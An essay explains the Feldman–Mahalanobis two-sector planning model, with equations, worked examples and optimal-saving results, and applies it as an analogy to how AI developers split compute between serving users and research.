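# The Feldman–Mahalanobis two-sector model as an analogy for reinvesting AI compute

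## The two planning models and the question about AI compute

The Feldman–Mahalanobis model is a theory of how a poor country can grow faster by using its new machinery to make more machinery before it makes more goods for its people. Grigory Feldman, an electrical engineer at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning commission, published the first version in 1928. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published a shorter one in 1953. Both start from a choice about how to use this year's steel and machine tools. A country can put them into textile mills and soon have more cloth, or it can put them into steelworks and machine-tool plants. The second option delays the cloth but lets the country later build textile mills faster than it could before.

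A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar decision to make about its computer chips. It can use them to run its existing models for users now, or to develop better models that would do more for users later. The resemblance may be shallow. No published work appears to apply Feldman's or Mahalanobis's model by name to AI, so anyone making the comparison has to combine separate literatures on development planning and the economics of AI.

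### From Marx's departments to Feldman's sectors

Capital goods are goods that firms use to produce other goods, such as machine tools, steel mills and power stations. Consumer goods are the goods and services that people use directly. In the second volume of *Capital*, Karl Marx used this distinction to divide the economy into Department I, which makes means of production, and Department II, which makes consumer goods. He worked out what each department has to supply to the other for the economy to stay the same size every year ("simple reproduction") or to grow ("expanded reproduction").

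Several Soviet economists of the mid-1920s took up this scheme, as Nicolas Spulber recounts in his introduction to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* (1964), a collection of their writings in English. P. I. Popov and L. Litoshenko used it for an early table of what each industry supplies to the others. Evgeny Preobrazhensky used it to study trade between state industry and private producers. Feldman wanted to know how fast the country could industrialise. He thought Marx's scheme applied to any society, but that its form suited the study of markets and a planner needed a different form.

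Feldman objected that Marx sorted production by the kind of good. Cotton and yarn are means of production, so the cotton plantation and the spinning mill fall in Department I, while the weaving mill, which makes cloth, falls in Department II. In *National Income and Its Growth*, the English text of his 1928 report to Gosplan, Feldman saw no basis for this split, because all three are stages of one process that ends in cloth. The split also hides a distinction that matters to a planner, since Department I includes both the yarn needed to maintain this year's supply of cloth and the additional looms that would increase it.

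So Feldman redefined the two sectors by function. His capital-goods sector includes every activity that expands capacity in either sector or replaces obsolete capital. His consumer-goods sector includes everything needed to keep consumption at its present level. For shirts, that means the whole chain of production, including the repair of ordinary wear on the looms. If all other activity in the country stopped, this sector could keep supplying the same number of shirts, but it could not increase that number.

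This division can split a single firm between the two sectors. A steelworks belongs to the consumer-goods sector when its steel replaces a worn part in a loom, and to the capital-goods sector when its steel goes into an additional loom. Feldman conceded in a footnote that planners could make the division only in their accounts, since it did not match the list of enterprises. He treated the ratio of the capital in the capital-goods sector to the capital in the consumer-goods sector as the basic index of a country's economic structure, because it limits how fast consumption can grow. He showed that even a country that wants no growth in consumption needs some capital-goods sector, because equipment becomes obsolete, and that the faster it does so, the larger the sector has to be.

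### Mahalanobis's version and Domar's rediscovery

Mahalanobis set out his version in *Some observations on the process of growth of national income* (1953), an article in the statistical journal *Sankhya*. He later described how he used it in a paper printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. In 1954–55 the planners divided India's total investment into a fraction for making capital goods and a fraction for making consumer goods, each with its own ratio of extra output to investment. Using estimates of those ratios and of total investment, they chose the fractions that would let the economy grow at about five per cent a year. The March 1955 draft framework for India's Second Five-Year Plan was based on this calculation.

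The ploughback share, λ, is the fraction of new capital that goes back into making capital goods. Feldman's ratio describes how existing capital is divided between the two sectors. Feldman showed that for both sectors to grow at the same steady rate, new capital has to be divided between them in the same proportions as existing capital. A country that wants to raise the capital-goods sector's share of capital must therefore plough back more than that sector's present share for a time.

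Mahalanobis seems not to have known of Feldman's work. Boianovsky (2022), in *Domar, the West and Russian economics*, calls the Indian model an independent development, and by the time Mahalanobis built it, he had little chance of coming across Feldman's. Critics had publicly attacked Feldman in 1930, partly for relying on mathematics, and he published no economics after that year. His Gosplan colleague N. A. Kovalevskii discussed the model in print in 1930, but it then disappeared from Soviet economics for more than three decades.

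Feldman's model came back by way of the United States. Evsey Domar, an American economist who had grown up in the Russian-speaking city of Harbin in Manchuria, was already well known for his own growth model. In 1950 he had dismissed Marx's scheme as a "stone axe". Around 1952 Gregory Grossman, then a student of Soviet economics at Harvard, pointed him to Feldman's article, and Domar changed his mind about what Marx's scheme could do. Domar's *A Soviet model of growth* (1957) turned Feldman's long and often obscure report into a compact model and noted its likeness to Mahalanobis's. Some histories say that Domar took his own model of the 1940s from the Soviet debates. Boianovsky rejects this because Domar had not heard of Feldman when he wrote that model.

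Mahalanobis's article came out four years before Domar's essay and eleven years before the English translation of Feldman. These dates weigh against reading a claim of influence into Hagemann's (2022) *Feldman and the Strategy for Economic Growth*, which lists Mahalanobis's model among the signs that Feldman's approach had gained new appeal as development planning spread.

### What the models assume

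Feldman's model assumes a closed economy, so the country has to make every machine it installs. A country that trades could instead sell cloth abroad and buy a rolling mill with the proceeds. The assumption fitted the politics of the time. *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* (Spulber, 1964) describes how, in December 1925, the Communist Party stopped counting on revolutions abroad and resolved to build full socialism in the Soviet Union alone.

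Feldman assumed that workers were available in any number and with any mix of skills, so only capital could limit growth. With a limited workforce, he wrote, growth would depend on output per worker instead. Domar came to think that the assumption of plentiful labour was the model's one basic defect. Boianovsky reports his 1966 objection that even surplus workers "had to be fed, clothed and housed". This weakens the separation between the two sectors. In the model, cloth and bread are purely final products, so a planner can hold back their growth without slowing the construction of steelworks. In practice, the workers who build steelworks need these goods, and how well they live affects how well they work.

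Feldman assumed that the productivity of capital, meaning yearly output per unit of capital, stays constant in each sector. He pointed to American industry, where he found no tendency for it to rise over the previous decade. But he did not think it was fixed in the Soviet Union, where factories used their equipment so poorly that extra shifts and better organisation could raise output a great deal. His list of the steps that would raise growth soonest puts better use of existing capital ahead of a larger capital-goods sector, even though he is now associated with investment in heavy industry. The constant was therefore a way to isolate the effect of the economy's structure, and he varied its value in his tables to see how much difference it made.

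Finally, a planner can choose which sector gets new machines but cannot move them to another sector once they are installed. Feldman's example was that nobody can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom, or adapt a rolling mill to make cloth. Economists call such capital non-shiftable. Boianovsky points out that the plant a country has inherited therefore determines how much it can invest this year, however much its people are willing to save. If the country has few machine-building plants, going without new clothes will not raise investment, because the idle looms cannot make machine tools. Without this assumption, the planner could move capacity from cloth to machinery whenever more saving seemed wise.

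### Compute and its uses

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), on which AI systems are developed and run. An AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers, using large amounts of text and other data, until the outputs are good. Inference is running the trained model, and serving is inference for users. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Train once, deploy many* that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Training takes a large amount of compute before anyone can use the model, and the compute for serving then grows with the number of users.

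Developers also need compute for experiments that test a method before they commit a large training run to it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore treats an AI firm as choosing its training compute, inference compute, research compute and human labour. A comparison with Feldman's model needs a coarser division by purpose, like his. Research compute here is broader than in that paper and covers experiments, training runs, and AI systems that do AI research. The research share, u, is the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to these uses.

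When AI systems do research, their inference is also research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models that process mathematically and uses "compute" to mean the inference compute on which automated researchers run. A copy of a model is serving customers when it answers a tax question, while an identical copy on an identical chip is doing research when it looks for a better training method. In Feldman's accounts, a steelworks could likewise belong to either sector, depending on its use.

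Outsiders can't easily see how developers divide their compute. For its forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) assumes that 40 per cent goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest includes both serving and experiments, so the figures don't show how much goes to research.

The compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim has said that research and deployment compete for compute inside the leading companies, so more for research leaves less for deployment. A reader who quoted the remark on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about technology and China, disputed that the tradeoff was so direct, arguing that research teams get a compute budget in advance and always queue enough experiments to use nearly all of it. That is a fair point about how quickly capacity moves from week to week, but someone still has to set the budget, and compute that goes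 to research for the year is not available to serve users that year.

Governments also face a version of this choice. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) recommends that the IndiaAI Mission, India's public AI programme, devote more of the compute it provides to inference and less to training, because the value lies in deployment. This is nearly the reverse of what Mahalanobis advised in 1955. The recommendation is feasible partly because India's AI economy is open, whereas Feldman's model assumed a closed economy with no foreign supplier. India can therefore adapt open-source models, as the paper proposes, instead of developing its own frontier models.

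*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation might affect the economy, is probably the closest thing to a formal treatment of the choice. It divides compute between training more capable models and running them (inference), and it lets investment respond to the results. But *GATE* is based on modern growth economics and has no separate sector of machines that make machines. *Efficiency vs Capability* leaves the division of compute among all its roles to future research.

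The closest match between the planning models and an AI developer looks like this:

| In the planning models | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Machines and plant | Compute |
| Consumer-goods sector | Serving users |
| Capital-goods sector | Research compute |
| Ploughback share λ, a fraction of new capital goods | Research share u, a fraction of all compute |
| More machines | More capable models |

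Compute used to improve AI is like steel used to build steel mills in that neither is available to consumers today and both are supposed to benefit them later. But some of the pairings in the table are strained. A GPU can in principle serve users one day and run experiments the next, while a loom can't switch from making cloth to making machines. Users also pay the developer, which can use the money to buy more chips. The pairing in the last row is weaker still. A new steel mill adds to the stock of mills without making each one more productive, whereas AI research raises capability, A, the useful work done per unit of compute, without adding chips. Feldman held productivity constant and let the stock of capital grow, so a developer that does only research is doing almost the opposite. The difference may matter a good deal for growth, because Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to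 replicate themselves would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically, while machines able to improve themselves might not be.

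## How the share ploughed back into capital goods sets long-run growth

In Feldman's model, all growth comes from machines that make more machines, and the machines never improve. The long-run growth rate therefore depends on how much new capital each unit of capital in the capital-goods sector makes in a year, and what share of that new capital is ploughed back into the sector. Feldman worked mainly with the ratio between the two sectors' capital stocks. Domar's 1957 restatement focused instead on the ploughback share, λ, as Mahalanobis had done, which makes the algebra much shorter.

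### The equations

Let K1 be the capital in the capital-goods sector and K2 the capital in the consumer-goods sector. Each sector's yearly output is its capital multiplied by the productivity of that capital:

I = β1K1

C = β2K2

Here I is the output of new capital goods, which is also the country's total investment because a closed economy has no other source of machines. C is consumption. If β1 is 0.3, machine-building plant worth 100 produces new plant worth 30 every year.

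The planners put a fraction λ of the new capital goods into the capital-goods sector and the rest into the consumer-goods sector. So K1 grows by λI a year and K2 by (1 − λ)I. Since I is always β1 times K1, an addition of λI to K1 raises yearly investment by λβ1I. Investment therefore grows at the constant rate λβ1:

I(t) = I(0)e^(λβ1t)

Here t is the number of years, and e (about 2.718) is the constant used to calculate continuous compound growth. The formula does not include β2, the productivity of the consumer-goods sector, because consumer-goods factories such as textile mills make no machines, however efficient they are.

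Consumption rises each year by the output of the new mills, which is β2(1 − λ)I. Adding up these yearly increases gives

C(t) = C(0) + β2(1 − λ)I(0)(e^(λβ1t) − 1)/(λβ1)

A higher λ reduces the factor (1 − λ), so fewer new mills open at first. It also raises the exponent, so the supply of machines for building mills grows faster. The second effect starts small but compounds. For any λ between 0 and 1, the growth rate of consumption tends towards λβ1.

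Both extreme choices are bad for consumers in the long run. If the planners put every new machine into textile mills, the capital-goods sector stays the same size and adds the same number of mills each year, so the percentage growth of consumption falls towards zero. If they use every new machine to make more machines, investment grows as fast as it can, but consumption never rises.

### A worked example

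Suppose a country has capital worth 100, with 10 in the capital-goods sector and 90 in the consumer-goods sector. Productivity is 0.3 in both, so the country initially makes capital goods worth 3 and consumer goods worth 27 a year. If its planners ploughed one tenth of the new capital goods back into the capital-goods sector, matching that sector's present share of capital, both sectors would grow at 3 per cent a year indefinitely. Suppose the planners want faster growth and are choosing between ploughback shares of 0.2 and 0.6.

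Total output grows at 3 per cent at the outset whichever they choose, because a new machine is equally productive in either sector. The choice only decides how much of the extra output is cloth and how much is machinery. With λ = 0.2, consumption at first rises by 0.72 a year, and with λ = 0.6 by half as much. It then develops as follows:

| Year | Consumption with λ = 0.2 | Consumption with λ = 0.6 |
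|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 31.2 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 36.9 | 37.1 |
| 15 | 44.5 | 54.8 |
| 20 | 54.8 | 98.2 |
| 30 | 87.6 | 467.8 |

Yearly consumption in the country with the higher share falls further behind for about 5.8 years, until the two plans add equal amounts to yearly consumption. The gap is then at its widest, about 1.3, or 4 per cent of consumption. The country's yearly consumption draws level after 9.7 years, and its total consumption since the start draws level after 13.4 years.

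The long-run rates in this example are 6 and 18 per cent. Consumption growth approaches these rates slowly. With λ = 0.2, it is 4.4 per cent after twenty years and 5.0 per cent after thirty. No country has kept up growth of 18 per cent for thirty years, so the last row of the table is best read as a reason not to extend the formula that far.

The date at which consumption draws level does not depend on most of the numbers in the example. When the two consumption paths are set equal, C(0) drops out, because both plans start with the same mills. The term β2I(0) multiplies both sides and drops out too. This leaves

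(0.8/0.2)(e^(0.2β1t) − 1) = (0.4/0.6)(e^(0.6β1t) − 1)

The solution is β1t = 2.91, which gives 9.7 years when β1 is 0.3 and 19.4 years when it is 0.15. The number of steelworks and the productivity of the textile mills cancel out, so they don't affect the wait, only how much consumption the country gives up and later gains. They also cancel out of the calculations that give 5.8 and 13.4 years. If the model did describe an AI developer, the developer's β1 would therefore be the important figure. If β1 were 3, ten times the value used here, the wait would fall from 9.7 years to about one year.

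Mahalanobis's own figures were much less dramatic. *Um Precursor dos Modelos de Decisão* (Monteiro, 1970) reprints a table from his 1953 article for an economy that starts with a national income of 1,000 and initially invests 5 per cent of it. Productivity is 0.1 in the capital-goods sector and 0.3 in the consumer-goods sector. (The reprinted heading gives 0.13 for the second figure, but only 0.3 reproduces the results.) After 15 years, income is between 1,223 and 1,226 whether the ploughback share is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. After 50 years, it is 1,904 with a share of 0.1 and 2,354 with a share of 0.3.

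Those figures are for income, which includes new machines as well as cloth. On the same assumptions, a share of 0.3 yields more income than a share of 0.1 after about 16 years, but more consumption only after nearly 25. The income figures alone therefore make the sacrifice look about nine years shorter than it is.

### Feldman's limit on growth

Feldman approached the problem from the other end, by asking which division of capital could sustain a given rate of growth. He was looking for what he called "harmonious development", in which both sectors grow at the same constant rate. The ploughback share then has to equal the capital-goods sector's share of existing capital, which gives

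growth rate = β1 × K1/(K1 + K2)

The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, lists the link between growth and the two capital stocks as Feldman's first theorem and the rule for dividing new capital as his second.

*National Income and Its Growth* gives an example in which the proportions of capital don't fit the growth target. Planners want consumption to grow by 20 per cent a year, β1 is 0.94, and K2 is 4.7 times K1. The capital-goods sector makes new capital worth 0.94K1. Raising K2 by 20 per cent takes 0.2 × 4.7K1, which is also 0.94K1, so the planners can hit their target this year only if they add nothing to K1. By next year K2 is more than 5.6 times K1, and they could hit the target again only by running down the machine-building plants. To keep up 20 per cent growth indefinitely, K2 can be no more than 3.7 times K1.

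The same formula limits balanced growth to less than β1 as long as the country makes any consumer goods, because the capital-goods sector's share of capital is then less than one. In the second part of the report, *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth of the Quantities NDp, NDU*, Feldman explained this limit in physical terms. Even if the capital-goods sector kept everything it made, it could not grow faster than its own output allowed. He also described the route to balanced growth that the modern equations follow. If planners fix K1's growth rate above K2's current rate, K2's growth speeds up until the two rates are equal.

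As growth approaches the ceiling, each further step becomes more expensive. The formula gives these balanced growth rates for two of the values of β1 that Feldman used:

| K1/K2 | Share of capital in the capital-goods sector | Growth if β1 = 0.485 | Growth if β1 = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 16.2% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 32.3% | 62.7% |
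| 5 | 83% | 40.4% | 78.3% |

Raising the ratio from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the growth rate, while raising it from 2 to 5 increases growth by only a quarter. Feldman concluded that raising the ratio was particularly effective only up to 1 or 2. Very few planners would come near that range, since at a ratio of 1, half the country's capital already makes nothing for consumers.

The growth rates in the table are high because Feldman's productivity figures are high. Western development economists of the 1950s usually estimated that a country needed three or four units of new capital for each extra unit of yearly output, a productivity of about 0.25 to 0.33. At a productivity of 0.3, a ratio of 0.5 gives growth of 10 per cent instead of 16.

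### Why Feldman put fuller use of capital first

Since growth is β1 multiplied by a share, a planner can raise it by raising either one. Feldman used a numerical example to compare what each option would require. In his example, productivity is 0.485 in both sectors, the ratio K1/K2 is 0.2, and consumption is growing at 8.1 per cent a year. The planners want to double that rate to 16.2 per cent.

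They can begin by using the consumer-goods plants more intensively, for example by adding shifts. An 8.1 per cent rise in β2 adds the required 8.1 points to the growth of consumption. The plants need larger stocks of materials and other working capital for this, but no new machines. Feldman assumed that such stocks made up a fifth of all capital and rose in proportion to output, so the additional stocks equal 1.62 per cent of K2.

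Using the machine-building plants more intensively requires more capital. Raising β1 from 0.485 to 0.94 brings growth to 15.7 per cent, slightly short of the target. (The English text gives a ratio of 2 for this growth rate, but by the formula it is still 0.2.) Working capital in the sector roughly doubles, so K1 has to rise by about a fifth, an increase equal to 4 per cent of K2.

The last option is to leave productivity alone and raise the ratio to 0.5. K1 then has to grow by an amount equal to 30 per cent of K2. Feldman gives 20 per cent in his closing list, which contradicts his working a few lines earlier. On either figure, this option requires by far the most investment. Even if the country ploughed back every machine it made, raising the ratio that far would take almost two years, and consumption would not grow in the meantime.

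Feldman used these figures to rank the options in the order given here. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a rise of 8.1 per cent in β2 lifts consumption only once. To keep consumption growing at 16.2 per cent, β2 would have to rise by another 8.1 per cent every year, whereas a higher β1 or a higher ratio raises the growth rate permanently. The first option requires so little partly because it speeds up growth for only one year. Feldman accepted that productivity could rise only so far, and he noted that his example left out costs such as housing for additional workers.

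He had evidence that the Soviet Union was still some way from that limit. Using official figures, he calculated that output per unit of capital had risen from 0.53 in 1924/25 to 0.69 in 1927/28. These ratios cover the whole economy because the statistics did not let him separate his two sectors. In 1926/27, by his estimate, better use of capital contributed more to growth than new capital did. He thought the ratio could reach 1.5. That seems very optimistic, since he had found no upward trend in American industry and much of the Soviet rise came in the first of the three years, when the ratio went from 0.53 to 0.62.

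Feldman saw fuller use of capital as a way to keep growth high until the country could build a larger capital-goods sector. *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* summarises his advice to policymakers in much the same way. He warned that if consumption kept growing quickly because existing plants were being used more intensively, the country might soon be unable to sustain that pace without a higher K1/K2.

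In a 1929 article, *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans*, Feldman applied this reasoning to the first Five-Year Plan, which aimed to raise the growth of national income from 7.5 per cent to about 17 per cent a year. Growth of 17 per cent would require the country to invest 38 per cent of its income if output per unit of capital stayed at 0.45, but only 23 per cent if it were 0.75. In Feldman's second variant, this ratio climbs from 0.45 to 0.75 over the plan. The first step, from 0.45 to 0.51, raises output by 13 per cent without any new capital. He therefore found that in the first two years some of the country's capital would be surplus to the plan, and that the country could sell it abroad.

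The same article includes Feldman's calculation of the productivity of capital implied by the official plan. He found that in industry it had been rising but was due to fall over the plan period, mainly because fixed capital would grow so fast. This counts against the model, in which β1 stays the same however quickly planners add machines. If rapid investment itself lowers β1, a higher λ raises growth by less than the formula predicts, and the wait for higher consumption is longer.

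### Machines that wear out

The equations so far leave out depreciation. If a fraction δ of each sector's capital wears out each year, the capital-goods sector still adds λβ1K1 to its own capital but loses δK1, so its growth rate falls to λβ1 − δ. Planners then have to plough back a share λ of at least δ/β1 to stop the sector from shrinking.

With δ at 2 per cent, the growth rates in the worked example fall from 6 and 18 per cent to 4 and 16, and the minimum ploughback share is about 7 per cent. With λ = 0.6, the consumer-goods sector at first receives 1.2 of new capital a year while 1.8 wears out. Consumption now falls for about two and a half years and does not return to its starting level until year 4.7. The higher-share plan still catches up with the lower-share plan in consumption after 9.7 years, because wear reduces consumption by the same proportion under both.

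*Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), a teaching note on Russian economic history, sets out the model in yearly steps, with depreciation, and plots consumption for ploughback shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Its final formula for consumption omits the country's existing consumer-goods capital, so a high share appears to cut consumption drastically at once. That can't happen in the model when there is no depreciation, as in the plotted case, because the existing mills go on making cloth whatever the planners do with the new machines.

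In Feldman's accounts, routine repairs belong to the consumer-goods sector, so the capital-goods sector has to replace only obsolete equipment. If a fraction a of all capital becomes obsolete each year, a country needs K1/K2 = a/(β1 − a) just to hold consumption steady. With β1 at 0.485 and a at 5 per cent, this ratio is about 0.11. If the ratio is lower, consumption shrinks in the long run.

Scrapping old machines slows growth unless the new ones produce more per unit of capital. Feldman criticised the view that every technical improvement raises output per unit of capital. A new machine that doubles what each worker makes but costs three times as much as the old one may be a poor investment for a country short of capital. He warned against copying the techniques of the leading industrial countries without checking their output per unit of capital, because firms there chose machines for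 profit, and a machine could be profitable just by saving wages.

### The difference from the Harrod–Domar model

The best-known growth formula of the period comes from the Harrod–Domar model, which has only one sector. The country makes a single good, which it can either consume or install as capital. With capital K, yearly output is βK. If the country saves a fraction s of its output, capital grows by sβK a year, so the growth rate is sβ. Development planners usually wrote this as g = s/v, where v is the amount of new capital needed for one more unit of yearly output.

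In this model a country can decide how much to save. If the country in the worked example, with capital of 100 and productivity of 0.3, raises its saving rate from 10 to 60 per cent, consumption immediately drops from 27 to 12 and growth jumps to 18 per cent. Consumption is back at 27 after four and a half years.

In Feldman's model the government cannot raise the saving rate immediately, because the country can invest only what its machine-building plants can make. They can make 3 this year, so the saving rate is 10 per cent. With a ploughback share λ of 0.6, the saving rate rises to 33 per cent after ten years and 53 per cent after twenty, and approaches 60 per cent in the long run. Feldman's model then agrees with the one-sector model, because when productivity is the same in both sectors the saving rate s ends up equal to λ and growth is sβ. During the transition, the one-sector country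 suffers a severe loss of consumption and gets rapid growth immediately, while Feldman's country gives up much less at any one time but waits years for its growth rate to rise.

The planners do choose the saving rate out of additional income. Of each year's increase in output, λβ1I consists of capital goods and (1 − λ)β2I of consumer goods, so the marginal saving rate is

λβ1/(λβ1 + (1 − λ)β2)

Monteiro uses this relation to work out what Mahalanobis's choice for India implied. With a ploughback share of one third, and productivities of 0.20 and 0.65 in the two sectors, Indians would have to save about 13 per cent of every increase in income. The two productivities are quite different here, so putting a third of new capital into making capital goods requires far less than a third of extra income to be saved. (Mahalanobis later divided the consumer-goods sector into three, but λ kept the same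 role.)

Foreign trade removes the restriction on saving, because a country that can buy machines abroad can choose how much to invest regardless of the plants it has inherited. In a 1928 article, Feldman found that in this case, if productivity is equal and constant in both sectors, income grows in proportion to sβ, the share invested (s) multiplied by the productivity of capital (β). He made little use of this formula because he expected a country under "capitalist encirclement" to develop largely as a closed economy.

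Harrod and Domar meant something different by their formula. Boianovsky (2015), in *Beyond capital fundamentalism*, explains that both were worried about demand in rich market economies. Domar wanted to know how fast income would have to grow for buyers to absorb everything that new factories could make. The answer was the saving rate multiplied by the productivity of investment. But nothing ensured that income would grow that fast, and a country that saved more was more likely to end up with idle factories. The economist Joan Robinson likewise argued that when people save more, the economy has to grow faster to stay in balance, but their saving gives nobody a reason to expand.

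Development planners of the 1950s knew this and adapted the formula. Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, seems to have been the first, in 1952, when he used it to calculate how much a poor country had to save to reach a growth target. Robinson accepted this use where a government decided how much to invest. Feldman's model requires the same condition, since it assumes that every new machine will be used. A private company has no such assurance and must find customers.

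Both formulas also depend on the productivity of capital being a cause of growth, which some economists doubted by the 1960s. Boianovsky describes a 1966 study by Harvey Leibenstein, who compared 18 rich and poor countries over short periods. The faster a country grew, the less new capital it appeared to need for each extra unit of output. That pattern makes sense if growth comes largely from something else, such as technical progress, and the ratio of new capital to new output reflects how much growth there was. Domar had suggested as much about his own model. The finding is about the short run, and the critics did not dispute that countries which invest more grow faster over long periods. But a planner who measures β1 in years of rapid technical progress and then treats it as a constant in λβ1 will credit the machines with growth that came from better methods, and will expect too much from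 ploughing more of them back.

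## How much present consumption to give up

A planner can use the growth equations to work out what each ploughback share leads to, but not which one to choose. Picking the share with the highest growth isn't a good enough rule, because it can leave consumption no higher than before. The country in the worked example starts with a tenth of its capital in the capital-goods sector. If λ = 1, its yearly output of capital goods rises from 3 to about 1,210 in twenty years and its national income grows to 41 times its starting level, but consumption stays at 27.

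Choosing a share slightly below 1 doesn't solve the problem, because for every share below 1, a higher one eventually yields more consumption. A share of 0.9 yields more than a share of 0.6 after about 20 years, but a share of 0.99 takes 89 years to overtake 0.9. A planner who cares only about the distant future therefore has no best constant share.

Feldman wrote in *National Income and Its Growth* that his analysis gave no indication of how far it was worth raising the growth rate. He thought "production for its own sake" was conceivable in a socialist economy only if it was temporary and led to faster growth of consumption afterwards. Mahalanobis similarly called the continual expansion of consumer goods and services the ultimate aim, and machinery and energy the means, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. How long this temporary phase should last depends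 on what the planner values.

### The best plan for given preferences

The problem is to find the path of λ that gives the greatest total benefit from consumption over all future years. S. Bose solved it completely for the two-sector model in 1968. Partha Dasgupta published a study of optimal growth with non-transferable capital in 1969, and Weitzman's *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital* (1971) restated Bose's solution compactly. To use this solution, the planner has to supply two numbers.

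The discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which the planner marks down future benefits simply because they come later. If ρ is 0.03, a benefit next year counts for about 3 per cent less than it would today. The planner's aversion to unequal consumption over time is η. When consumption doubles, one more shirt is worth half as much as before if η is 1, a quarter as much if η is 2, and an eighth if η is 3. A planner with a high η is therefore reluctant to ask people who are poor now to consume less for the sake of people who will be richer.

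Suppose that productivity is β in both sectors. By investing a unit of output instead of consuming it, the country gains β a year. Against this, the planner sets ρ for the delay, and also ηg if consumption is growing at rate g, because the people who get the goods later will have less need of them. More saving is worthwhile as long as β is larger than these two costs together. On the best steady path they are equal:

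β = ρ + ηg, so g = (β − ρ)/η

Steady growth equals the saving rate multiplied by β, so the target saving rate is

s* = (β − ρ)/(ηβ)

A country that could move its capital freely between sectors would adopt the saving rate s* at once. In Feldman's model, the existing plant determines the saving rate, so the country can reach s* only gradually, by choosing where to put new machines. If it starts below s*, the best plan puts every new machine into the capital-goods sector until the saving rate reaches s*, then keeps λ constant at s*. If it starts above s*, every new machine goes into the consumer-goods sector until the rate falls to s*. Weitzman considered starting below s* the historically relevant case.

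A machine yields β worth of new machines a year in the capital-goods sector, or β worth of cloth in a mill. As long as a machine is worth more to the planner than cloth that takes the same capital to make, all the new machines should therefore go to the capital-goods sector. In the example with η = 2, a machine is worth about six times as much as the cloth at the start. That ratio falls as the switch approaches, and the planner starts building mills again when the two are worth the same.

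The phase of full ploughback lasts

τ = (1/β) ln[(s*/(1 − s*)) ÷ (I(0)/C(0))]

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example β is 0.3 and I(0)/C(0) is 1/9. Let ρ be 0.03. A planner with η = 2 aims for a saving rate of 45 per cent, so people wait about 6.7 years without any rise in consumption, which then grows at 13.5 per cent a year. With η = 3 the target is 30 per cent, the wait is about 4.5 years, and growth is then 9 per cent. The table compares these plans with a country that keeps its initial proportions and grows at 3 per cent throughout, and with a planner whose η is only 1.

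| Year | Consumption at steady 3% growth | Best plan if η = 3 | Best plan if η = 2 | Best plan if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 36.4 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 27.0 |
| 15 | 42.3 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 49.2 | 108.9 | 163.6 | 114.5 |
| 30 | 66.4 | 268.0 | 631.1 | 1,704.2 |

The wait varies from 4.5 to 14.6 years, even though all three planners assume the same β and starting position. Only a planner with an η of 9 or more would keep the country's initial saving rate of 10 per cent or lower it. That result depends heavily on the assumption that β stays at 0.3 however much capital the country adds. The same assumption makes the later rows look implausible.

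Flat consumption during the wait is also a simplification, because the country is not replacing worn-out mills. If 2 per cent of all capital wears out each year, the planner with η = 2 waits 7.1 years, and consumption falls by 13 per cent in that time. Population growth of 2 per cent a year would have the same effect on consumption per head.

These results partly vindicated Mahalanobis. He had set the ploughback share from outside his model, as Chakravarty (1980), in *Relevance of Growth Models to Development Planning*, points out, while arguing that capital goods deserved priority in the early stages. The work of the 1960s arrived at a much stronger conclusion for a country like India, which on these assumptions should at first have put all its new capital goods into that sector. (Weitzman found that this often survives the addition of a third sector for raw materials.)

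The same results count against holding λ constant. In *Letter to P.C. Mahalanobis* (1954), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had objected that he saw no economic meaning in a fixed division of investment between the sectors. He preferred to start from the saving rate, which had been roughly constant when averaged over business cycles. On the best path, the planner does aim at a saving rate, and λ drops from 1 to s* on the way. But the saving rate isn't constant either, because it has to climb to its target.

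### What a short horizon does

Suppose the planner now wants to maximize total consumption over the next T years, instead of counting every future year. Every shirt counts equally, and the machines left at the end have no value. A new machine installed in a mill today makes βT worth of cloth by the end of that period. If it is installed in a machine-building plant instead, it keeps making new machines, and if those all go into mills, they make β²T²/2 worth of cloth. Machine-building is therefore the better use only if T is greater than 2/β.

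With β at 0.3, that is 6.7 years, which is close to the earlier waiting time only by coincidence. A government that looked five years ahead would put every new machine into textile mills. If it looked fifteen years ahead, it would build only capital-goods plants for 8.3 years, then only mills for the remaining 6.7. Discounting, or any aversion to unequal consumption, would make it switch to mills sooner.

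Mahalanobis wanted the best growth rate "over a time horizon of a generation or more". The discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* uses a long horizon to justify a plant that would make machinery for fertiliser factories. India had spent perhaps 2,000 million dollars over fifteen years importing food grains, fertiliser and such machinery. "Looking 15 years ahead", a plant costing 100 million dollars seemed worthwhile. The argument would have been much weaker over five years, because the plant had to make the machinery, and the new factories had to make the fertiliser, before anyone harvested more grain.

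Short-sightedness can also distort investment in a country that trades. In a paper from the early 1970s, Biswas analysed an open economy with two sectors and capital that cannot be moved between them. If both sectors start with little capital, investors who expect today's conditions to continue will not divide their investment optimally.

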